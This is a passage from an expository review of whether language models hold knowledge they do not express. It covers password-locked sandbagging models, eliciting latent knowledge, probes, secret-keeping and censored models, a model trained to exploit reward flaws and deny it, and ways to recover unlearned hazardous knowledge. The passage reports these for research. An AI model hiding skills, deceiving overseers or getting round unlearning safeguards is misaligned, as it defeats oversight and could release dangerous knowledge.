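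Recombination is harder to establish. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 as 3 × 5 + 9. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, treated each part of such an expression as a reusable skill. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen. The researchers take this as evidence that the models were combining familiar parts in new ways.

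But practice on separate skills is often not enough for a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had learned two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples the model made no progress, even though it could solve each part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

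The two sides could be reconciled if models need some practice at combining skills and can then apply it more widely. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared training on ordinary problems with training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, training on pairs raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-weight model from 40% to 69%, and that of a 30-billion-weight model from 58% to 78%. These models had never trained on chains of three, so they had learned something general about linking problems. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, which is one reason the dispute has been hard to settle.

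### Hiding a skill and ceasing to use it

Password-locked models may make recovery look easier than it usually is. Their training keeps exercising the hidden skill whenever the password is present, so gradient updates preserve it, whereas they could overwrite a skill that a model has stopped using. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that the locked models usually learned the hidden skill by imitating a model specially trained for the task, which may have made it unusually easy to restore. When they trained very small models with the lock from the start, restoring the skill took two to four times as many examples.

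*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives a similar warning about models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning about their situation. Results do not always carry over even between artificial cases. Le and colleagues fitted their activation edit to models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt, and it restored almost none of the lost performance in password-locked models.

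The counting models are a closer but imperfect match for disuse. When b always occurred once more than a, counting a was still useful, so fine-tuning would tend to preserve it. Jain and colleagues found that without that pattern, and at the higher learning rate, fine-tuning changed which letters a Tracr model attended to, altering part of the old procedure.

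## Do models know things they do not say, and can it be read out?

Researchers who look for a hidden skill usually know the right answers, so they can tell when the skill has come back. They cannot check a model's answer this way when the model has inferred a fact that nobody else knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a paper from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, asks how to train a model to report such facts honestly.

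### The diamond in the vault

Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system's predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many series of actions and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. The search may find actions that let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, because the footage still looks good.

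Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second set of outputs that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on situations where they know the answer, and they have to hope that it will also answer honestly in situations where they don't.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

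| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, tampering obvious to people | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, tampering undetectable to people | No | Yes |

The training data can cover only the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so both reporters have the same loss and gradient descent could find either. If people label some examples wrongly, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

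Direct translation can also take some work. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The reporter would then have to search the points for the diamond and pick the matching category. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this mapping between a model's picture of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

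The Alignment Research Center then held a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the human simulator answers "yes" whether or not the theft is real. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, pick a scenario that fits the footage, and describe that. Its answers would vary widely without revealing where the diamond is.

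Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result of this kind. In their example, a model reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but no instrument records sunshine, so the reward cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. A model that gives its best guess can earn the same reward as one that gives whatever the developers would mark correct.

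According to the theorem, no training strategy that depends only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem gives no estimate of how likely a dishonest model is. It also does not cover strategies that use a model's internal calculations, which is one reason researchers want to read activations directly.

### What the predictor has to represent

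All of this assumes that the predictor represents the fact. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must in order to predict accurately. If the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because a thief is going to tamper with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a summary of a talk by Christiano posted by Gerlach, gives the simpler example of a video model that may infer the positions and speeds of objects because predicting the next frame requires them.

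This assumption is much narrower than assuming that networks keep everything. It applies to facts that help lower the training loss, which gradient descent therefore favors computing. The weights would store how people tamper with cameras in general, and the activations would represent that someone has tampered with this one.

The assumption is weakest for facts that don't affect the footage. If the thief leaves a copy that looks identical on camera throughout, the predictor can forecast the footage just as well without working out where the real diamond is. It might also use a shortcut, such as a learned link between certain actions and unchanged footage, as the bird classifiers did with backgrounds. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real model would be a messy mixture of heuristics, but they think it would probably also do something like explicit inference.

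### Two primes and their product

The compression dispute cannot settle whether a model has latent knowledge, as an example from arithmetic shows. Suppose someone multiplies two different four-digit primes, chosen at random, and puts only the product in a prompt. There are 1,061 four-digit primes and therefore 562,330 possible pairs, so identifying the pair takes about 19.1 bits. The product has no other prime factors, so it determines the pair.

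Any layer that gives different prompts different activations therefore has 19.1 bits of mutual information with the factors. By the injectivity theorem, this includes the last-token state of almost any transformer, even an untrained one with random weights. Such a network does not know the factors, although its activations determine them.

Suppose a trained model factorises the number, and a later layer represents the two primes instead of the product. That layer still has 19.1 bits of mutual information with the factors, and the same amount with the product, since multiplying the primes recovers it. Factorising the number therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged but increases the usable information about the factors. A simple decoder could read the primes from the later layer but not from the earlier one.

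A powerful decoder would hide this difference. A program that tries all 1,061 primes as divisors can find the factors from any layer that preserves the product. Its success would show that the layer kept the prompt and that the program can divide. For much larger primes, the program would need far more computation, but the mutual information between the layer and the factors would still be complete.

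The same distinction applies to the vault. The early footage and the actions may together determine whether the thief gets the diamond, so a layer that merely preserves these inputs would also "contain" the answer. A human simulator is a decoder that works out the answer itself, by recovering the predictor's inputs and predicted footage and then reasoning from them as a person would.

### Checking who did the work

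One safeguard is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels to check whether a probe has merely memorised its training data. They define selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control. A probe that scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% may reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than information in the network. A probe that scores 80% and 30% has a selectivity of 50 points.

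A control task detects memorising, but not the program that factorises. That program would score 100% on the real task and no better than chance on random labels, so its selectivity would be very high. To detect it, researchers need to run the same decoder on something that contains the input but not the trained model's computation, such as the prompt or the activations of an untrained network. If the decoder does equally well there, the model's activations have contributed nothing. Keeping the decoder weak also helps, although one that is too weak may miss knowledge that needs translation.

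Even if a fact passes these tests, the model may not be using it, which a causal test can check. Suppose a model correctly answers that 10,403, which is 101 × 103, is divisible by 101. Researchers find a component of its activations that seems to represent the smaller factor, and replace it with the same component from a prompt about 11,021, which is 103 × 107. If the answer changes to "no", the component affects the answer. But it might represent the whole number instead of the smaller factor. To test this, they can copy the component from a prompt about 10,807, which is 101 × 107, and ask the model whether 10,403 is divisible by 103. If the component represents only the smaller factor, the answer should still be "yes".

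*ChainSearch* (2026) describes a causal test of a related claim, that models represent whether their own reasoning is correct. The researchers built an arithmetic task in which a model searches for a solution and can back up after a wrong turn. A linear probe could read from the activations whether the reasoning was correct, but pushing the activations in the direction the probe found brought no consistent improvement, even where that direction was fairly stable.

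The model may not use this signal to guide its reasoning, or the researchers may need something more flexible than a push in one direction, as *ChainSearch* suggests. For latent knowledge, the choice of which output to test also matters. In the vault, the tampering is supposed to affect the predicted footage, whether or not it affects the reporter's answers, so a test that looked only at the answers could miss it.

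### Finding truth without labels

The best-known early attempt to find latent knowledge was contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. They wanted a probe for truth that needed no labels, because people cannot label facts they do not know. Their method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe converts the activations for the two versions into probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. Training then minimises

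(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, since exactly one of the answers is true. The second penalises uncertain answers, such as 0.5 for both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 have a loss of 1.45. Burns and colleagues reported that the resulting probes often answered more accurately than the models.

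However, truth is not the only property with this structure. Suppose half the questions mention a banana, and a probe gives (1, 0) to those and (0, 1) to the rest. Its loss is zero, but it has learned nothing about truth. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) proved that a probe can do the same with any yes-or-no property of the questions. In its experiments, the method sometimes found the opinion of a character in the prompt instead of the right answer. A human simulator can also satisfy the loss, since what people believe is consistent in the same sense.

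The *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, lists several other critiques from 2023. One of them, by Scott Emmons, is titled "Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search". If that is right, the method's good results depended less on its consistency requirement than on comparing paired statements that differ only in the answer.

Mallen and colleagues built a better test in 2023 with what they called quirky models. They trained language models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained Alice, so the researchers knew both the truth and what the model would say. Linear probes could recover the right answers from the activations even when the outputs were wrong, according to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026).

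This shows that a model's activations can represent an answer that the model does not give. But the training of quirky models, like that of the password-locked models, favored keeping the hidden knowledge, because quirky models needed it for every prompt that mentioned Alice. The result therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a gap between what a model represents and what it says.

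### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether ordinary chat models know things they do not say. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations does better on this measure than every score based on its outputs.

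The researchers used three output scores. Two were the probability that the model would write the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they showed the model the answer and measured how likely it was to call it true. The internal score came from a linear probe they trained on other questions. The table shows part of a real example from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which had to say which company produced the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

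| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

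By this definition, the model has complete internal knowledge of the fact, although it would usually answer "BMW". The definition depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave even the best answer a probability below one half, and it scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidates for each question were 1,000 sampled answers, plus the model's default answer and the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat the best output score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

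In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. Luck alone could produce that rate if each question had only about five different wrong answers, but 1,000 samples on a hard question probably include many more. The probe might also have responded to a difference in style, since the added answer came from a database and most of the wrong ones came from the model. But its training probably didn't teach it to do that, because the model had generated both the right and the wrong answers used there.

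The practical gains were smaller than the 40% figure. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the list of candidate answers always included the right one, but that requires someone to supply it.

### The choice of output score

The size of any gap between what a model knows and what it expresses depends on how well researchers measure what it expresses. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, scoring answers by asking the model whether they were true always worked better than scoring them by the model's probability of writing them. Most of Llama's apparent hidden knowledge disappeared under the better score. An even better score might reduce the gap further. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples, while the output scores were not.

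In the first version of *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues concluded that models hold more information about correctness than their outputs use. Using 50 questions with labelled answers, they calculated the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, then scored new answers by how far their activations pointed in that direction. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, this raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, five models scored from 72.1% to 81.2% with this method, compared with 28.7% to 39.5% with the output score.

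That comparison scored outputs only by the probability of writing each answer, which Gekhman and colleagues had found to be a weak score. The revised paper has "Mostly Not" in its title, and its abstract reverses the main finding. The direction now does worse than the best output score, except on TruthfulQA, so the earlier gains on science and general knowledge are no longer evidence of hidden knowledge. Most of what the direction captured was available from the outputs when the model was asked in the right way.

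TruthfulQA is a plausible exception because it consists of questions that people often get wrong. A model that has learned to predict human text will assign a high probability to the popular mistake, even if it also represents that the mistake is false. But true answers in the test may be worded differently from false ones, for example more cautiously, and 50 examples could be enough to learn that difference.

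A probe may also be measuring something that is not specific to the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the activations the question produced. On standard tests, a probe on the model's own activations did no better than one on another model's activations. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so a probe can do well by recognising hard questions. This does not directly undermine Gekhman and colleagues' result, which depends on ranking different answers to the same question. But the same comparison would be a useful control there, since a probe on another model's activations might rank the answers equally well.

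### Models that keep a secret

Researchers can also study unspoken knowledge by training it into a model. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) describes three kinds of model that use a secret but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word that it must never say. Another tailors its advice to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender. The third follows an extra instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

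The secret word and the user's gender are in the models' weights, but the hidden instruction is in each prompt. The researchers confirmed that the models used their secrets. For example, the gender model did well on questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, while the original model scored near chance.

A second, smaller language model then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The most effective ones needed no access to activations. In a prefill attack, the researchers write the first words of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as the start of a confession, and let the model continue. In a related method, that model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. These included the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to a middle layer, and the sparse autoencoder, a network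 trained to separate activations into features that people can interpret.

The Base64 model raises the same difficulty as the two primes, because anyone who has the prompt and can decode Base64 can work out the instruction. A capable guesser could therefore find the secret without learning anything about the model. Cywiński and colleagues prevented this by choosing a guesser that could not decode Base64.

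Secrets deliberately trained into a model may be unusually easy to find, because training on a narrow topic can leave obvious traces in the model's activations. To reduce these traces, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related text. Several of them then looked for a case that nobody had built for research.

### Censored models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models trained to avoid politically sensitive topics. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers tested two of these models on 90 questions across 12 topics and graded the answers against more than 1,500 facts compiled from an uncensored model's replies.

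Three methods worked most reliably. One was to drop the special formatting that marks a text as a chat and have the model continue a plain document. Another was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. The third was to fine-tune the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

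The unrelated examples could not have supplied the facts, which is good evidence that the facts were already in the weights. The plain-document method is a little harder to interpret. In one version, the text described a conversation with a "censored Chinese AI" and then introduced an "Unbiased AI", whose reply the model had to write. This text indicated what sort of answer to give, though not the details. The replies were also longer than with other methods, so they had room for more facts, and they often included false claims as examples of what a censored system would say.

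A model can also produce a true statement without representing it as true. For example, a model trained on both official and independent accounts of an event could write either one without representing which is right. However, when Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge their own answers, the models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run. The censored models thus seem to have information about which of their answers are false, and both methods can extract it.

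Dietz and colleagues similarly trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to review itself. The model had already learned to exploit invented flaws in its reward system, such as a supposed preference for mentioning countries' populations, and to deny doing so. They trained a small set of extra weights that switches on only after the model has answered and makes it review its answer honestly. The training examples included none of the invented flaws.

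| Reviewer | Exploiting answers detected | Normal answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The trained model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The original Llama is a useful baseline because it shows how much a reviewer can detect just by reading the answers. But it lacks both the best reviewer's knowledge of the flaws and its training in honest review, so the original Llama with the extra weights would be a fairer baseline. The written reviews are stronger evidence, since they often named the particular invented flaw, which neither the answers nor the review training had described. Each version was trained only once, and the figures are for the best of several wordings of the review request.

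### Probes that do not transfer

To read out a fact nobody knows, researchers have to train a probe on facts they do know and hope it still works. The evidence that it does is mixed. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that activations contain information about whether an answer is true, but that probes carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. They take this as evidence against a single, universal representation of truth. The first version of Armstrong and colleagues' paper offered a geometric explanation. In two of the models, the directions for science questions, general knowledge and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, so a score along one gave almost no information about scores along the others.

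Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) had more success. They trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model began to answer, whether its answer would be right. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. *No Answer Needed*, a post about the same research, adds that the probes did less well on arithmetic and harder reasoning, which fits the finding about similar skills. Since the probes read only the question, they may also have been recognising hard questions, as in the comparison between models.

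Test data can make probes look better than they are. Servedio (2025) argues that many earlier studies used artificial statements unlike anything a model would write, and that their results may not apply to a model's own text. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, divide a model's false answers into two kinds. Probes reliably detect the first kind, which has distinctive activations. The activations for the second kind largely overlap with those for true answers, so the usual detectors fail. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, which can happen whether the answer is true or false.

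This would be a serious limitation for the vault. A probe that had learned to track confident recall, or what people generally believe, would pass every test on known facts but could still miss the undetectable theft.

### Decoders with knowledge of their own

Some newer methods use a second language model to describe the first model's activations in ordinary sentences. This decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe and has learned a great deal about the world. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether its descriptions reveal what the first model knows.

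The researchers began with questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has. A decoder trained to answer questions about Llama's activations was right 64% of the time on average. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text of the prompt did equally well. The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from the activations at all positions in one layer. Another model then answered from the reconstructed text and did about as well as the decoder on most of the tasks. A decoder could therefore pass these tests by recovering the country's name from the activations and supplying the currency from its own training.

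To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the first model about invented people. In one version, the people's names fitted their countries and tastes, and the decoder often guessed the country correctly though it had never learned about these people. When they shuffled the details among the people, the decoder's answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones the first model had learned.

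In the last version, both the people and their details were invented. The decoders scored 0% in all six categories, even though tests had confirmed that the first model had learned the facts. They also scored 0% on a larger, similar set, even one that had also trained on the invented facts. A simple linear probe, tested on people it had not trained on, averaged 25%, compared with 10% for guessing.

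## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only block access to it?

A model can store facts that do not appear in its answers, so stopping it from giving an answer may not remove the fact. Developers may want to remove knowledge because someone has asked them to delete private data, because the model reproduces copyrighted books, or because the knowledge could help people build weapons. Retraining the model without the material would remove the knowledge, but is too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead alter the trained model, usually by briefly fine-tuning it on a "forget set" of text to lose and a "retain set" of text to keep.

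The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, made the strongest claim for unlearning on its web page about *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It wrote that other safeguards teach a model to refuse, but unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

### How the methods work

The most direct method is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the forget set:

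w_new = w_old + η∇L_forget

The plus sign raises the loss, so the model gives the chosen text a lower and lower probability. The loss is −log of that probability and has no upper limit, so there is no natural point at which to stop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that gradient ascent alone cut a model's score on the forget set to zero and did the same to its score on the retain set. Most versions therefore add ordinary training on the retain set:

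L = −L_forget + αL_retain

A larger α protects more of the model's other knowledge. A gentler variant, negative preference optimisation, lowers the text's probability relative to that under the original model and makes smaller updates as the probability falls.

Refusal training teaches the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" over the true answer to each question. Its immediate aim is more modest than that of gradient ascent, since the model only has to decline to answer instead of making something up. A related method trains the model on wrong answers.

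RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, scrambles the model's activations whenever a topic comes up. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on LessWrong, sets out its two aims. On the forget set, training pushes a layer's activations a′ towards a fixed random vector. On the retain set, it keeps them close to the original activations a:

forget loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖²

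Here u is a random direction and c is a large number. The later layers then receive meaningless numbers instead of a question about, say, dangerous viruses.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced RMU, reports that scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while general knowledge held up except in neighbouring subjects such as virology. Linear probes on every layer did only slightly better than chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". But RMU changed the weights of only three layers, and the paper also says that the method "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

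The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because RMU trains the model to scramble the activations that the probe reads. The probe would fail even if every fact were still in the weights of the layers that RMU does not change.

### Why a low score cannot show removal

If unlearning lowers a model's final score for the right answer by 6 points, the odds of that answer fall by a factor of e⁶, or about 403, so a probability of 90% drops to 2%. The model then fails the test, but whatever calculation favoured the answer still runs, as in the earlier example of Boston and Paris.

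A score can even be too low, because if a model gets every two-option question wrong, anyone can find the right answers by choosing the other option.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a definition that handles both cases. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and the training text gave that year. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the final weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

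I(U(θ);Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights before unlearning and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. A model that avoids "1948" in particular fails this test, because in the other world it would avoid "1949".

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so researchers try to extract the answers from the model instead. If they succeed, the knowledge was still there, provided that the method did not supply it, but one method's failure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Clever prompting is often enough to extract it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that models with excellent scores on a standard measure of forgetting still leaked information in 73% to 84% of their responses to adversarial prompts, compared with 88% without unlearning.

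### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model on 628 of the removed facts, then tested it on 157 others that could not be inferred from those 628. Measuring how quickly the model relearned the removed facts would instead have required a comparison with a model never trained on them.

The experiments used four kinds of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from different subjects, questions on hazardous topics with overlapping items removed, and the birthdays of invented people. Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

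This design avoids reteaching the test facts because the year of one event does not reveal the year of another. Retraining can improve scores on the test facts only by undoing an effect that unlearning had on all the facts, such as a general tendency to avoid the right answer. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. After training on some of them, it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

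For each method, they calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing would still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. The model would then have kept about 45 of the original 55 points above chance, so most of the knowledge would still be in place.

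Stronger unlearning didn't prevent the knowledge from being recovered. When Deeb and Roger used RMU to unlearn the years of events, they raised its strength until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, yet retraining still recovered most of the years. They also fine-tuned a model that other researchers had designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, it scored as well as the fine-tuned original model.

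The results differed for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a recent round of fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Assuming the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, that is about the rate expected from a model that had never seen them. These two methods may therefore have removed the birthdays, though the third, RMU, again did not. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Many unlearning benchmarks teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

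A test like this could miss facts that are blocked one at a time. To check for this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then made it unlearn some of them with the first half frozen. The knowledge had to be in the first half, which unlearning never changed. The model had to keep other birthdays from the same list, so unlearning couldn't simply block all birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%.

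Deeb and Roger accept that their test would probably fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on one problem improves performance on others.

### Rounding the weights brings text back

Retraining gives a model new data, however carefully researchers choose it. Zhang and colleagues found a way to recover unlearned text with no data at all. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. In its simplest form, it rounds every weight to a multiple of a step Δ:

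Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group. With N = 4, the unlearned models reproduced the forget set again.

The table shows one of their results for the Harry Potter novels. The score measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text. The unlearned model was trained using gradient ascent, with a penalty that kept its predictions on other text close to the original model's.

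| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

At full precision, the unlearned model was indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the novels in this round. At 4-bit precision, the unlearned model recovered 62 of the 72 points that separate the never-trained model from the original.

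This is some of the clearest evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in the weights. The rounded weights are a fixed function of the unlearned weights, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain any information about the novels that the unlearned weights lacked.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning typically uses a very low learning rate to avoid damaging the model. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the rounded values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and 0.00625 apart at 8 bits. A change of 0.0005 alters the rounded value only if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary, which happens to about one weight in 200 at 4 bits and about one in 12 at 8 bits. Most 4-bit weights therefore have the same values they would have had without unlearning.

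With the unlearning methods that tried to protect other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the forget-set knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4-bit precision. These averages should be read with the same caution as the recovery rate above, because on questions about a set of news articles, a model that had not trained on the articles scored about half as well as the original model.

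A higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the model most involved in the chosen text, made the unlearning survive 4-bit rounding much better. It also did more damage: in one case, a model's score fell from 6.7 to 0 on a test of factual knowledge and from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness. Surviving the rounding shows that the weights moved further, but does not prove that they no longer store the text.

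### Suppression near the output

If unlearning mostly blocks answers, it should change the last steps of a model's calculation more than the first. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in models that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They translated the English facts into four other languages, taught a model the facts in one of the five, and used refusal training to remove the facts about two authors.

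In a model that learned and unlearned in English, the score on the removed facts fell from 93 to about 3. Unlearning changed the activations for the same questions mainly in the later layers, and those in the early and middle layers stayed similar. A model taught in Turkish scored only 11 when asked about the authors in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by 55 points, from 99, which suggests that the languages share some of the calculation.

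Similar activations don't show that a fact is present, so Xiang and colleagues also tried to reverse the suppression. They made a second model unlearn other authors and measured the average shift this caused in each layer's activations. They subtracted that shift from the first model's activations as it answered questions about the removed authors. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, while random shifts of the same size helped much less. An average shift for other authors cannot contain the missing birthplaces and book titles, so those must have come from the unlearned model.

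The recovery figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the shift using the removed facts themselves. The contrast between early and late layers is also less sharp than it first appears, because in a second analysis of Chinese questions, the activations from before and after unlearning were already separate by the tenth layer. That analysis also showed that unlearning had moved the activations somewhere new rather than back to where they were before the model learned about the authors.

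### Relearning from harmless data

A general block should also fail when a developer later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. Earlier studies had concluded that fine-tuning restores removed material most when the new data covers the same topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, trace part of that conclusion to how one benchmark made the comparison. Its on-topic data set was larger, so a single pass through it involved more updates. When they gave every data set the same number of updates and compared the best result from each, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text restored those facts about as well as descriptions of the characters did.

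They suggest that sentence structure matters more than topic. To test this, they had a model unlearn ten invented authors of the same kind. The target questions gave an author's date and place of birth and asked for the full name. One group of retraining questions asked for other details about the same ten authors. The second group used the same format as the target questions but asked for the full names of other authors, whom the model still knew.

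For all three unlearning methods tested, training on the questions in the same format restored the missing names much better than training on the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, training on the same-format questions restored the names within a few updates, while training on the questions about the same authors restored none. Only the questions about the same authors contained the missing names, so the names that training on the same-format questions restored must have come from the weights.

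Yoon and colleagues found that the same-format questions produced activations and gradients closer to those of the target questions. Gradient ascent had apparently trained the model not to complete sentences of that format, and further training on the format reversed the effect. To prevent this, they reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. They report that this suppresses relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less harm to other knowledge. It removes one easy way to recover the facts, but there may be others.

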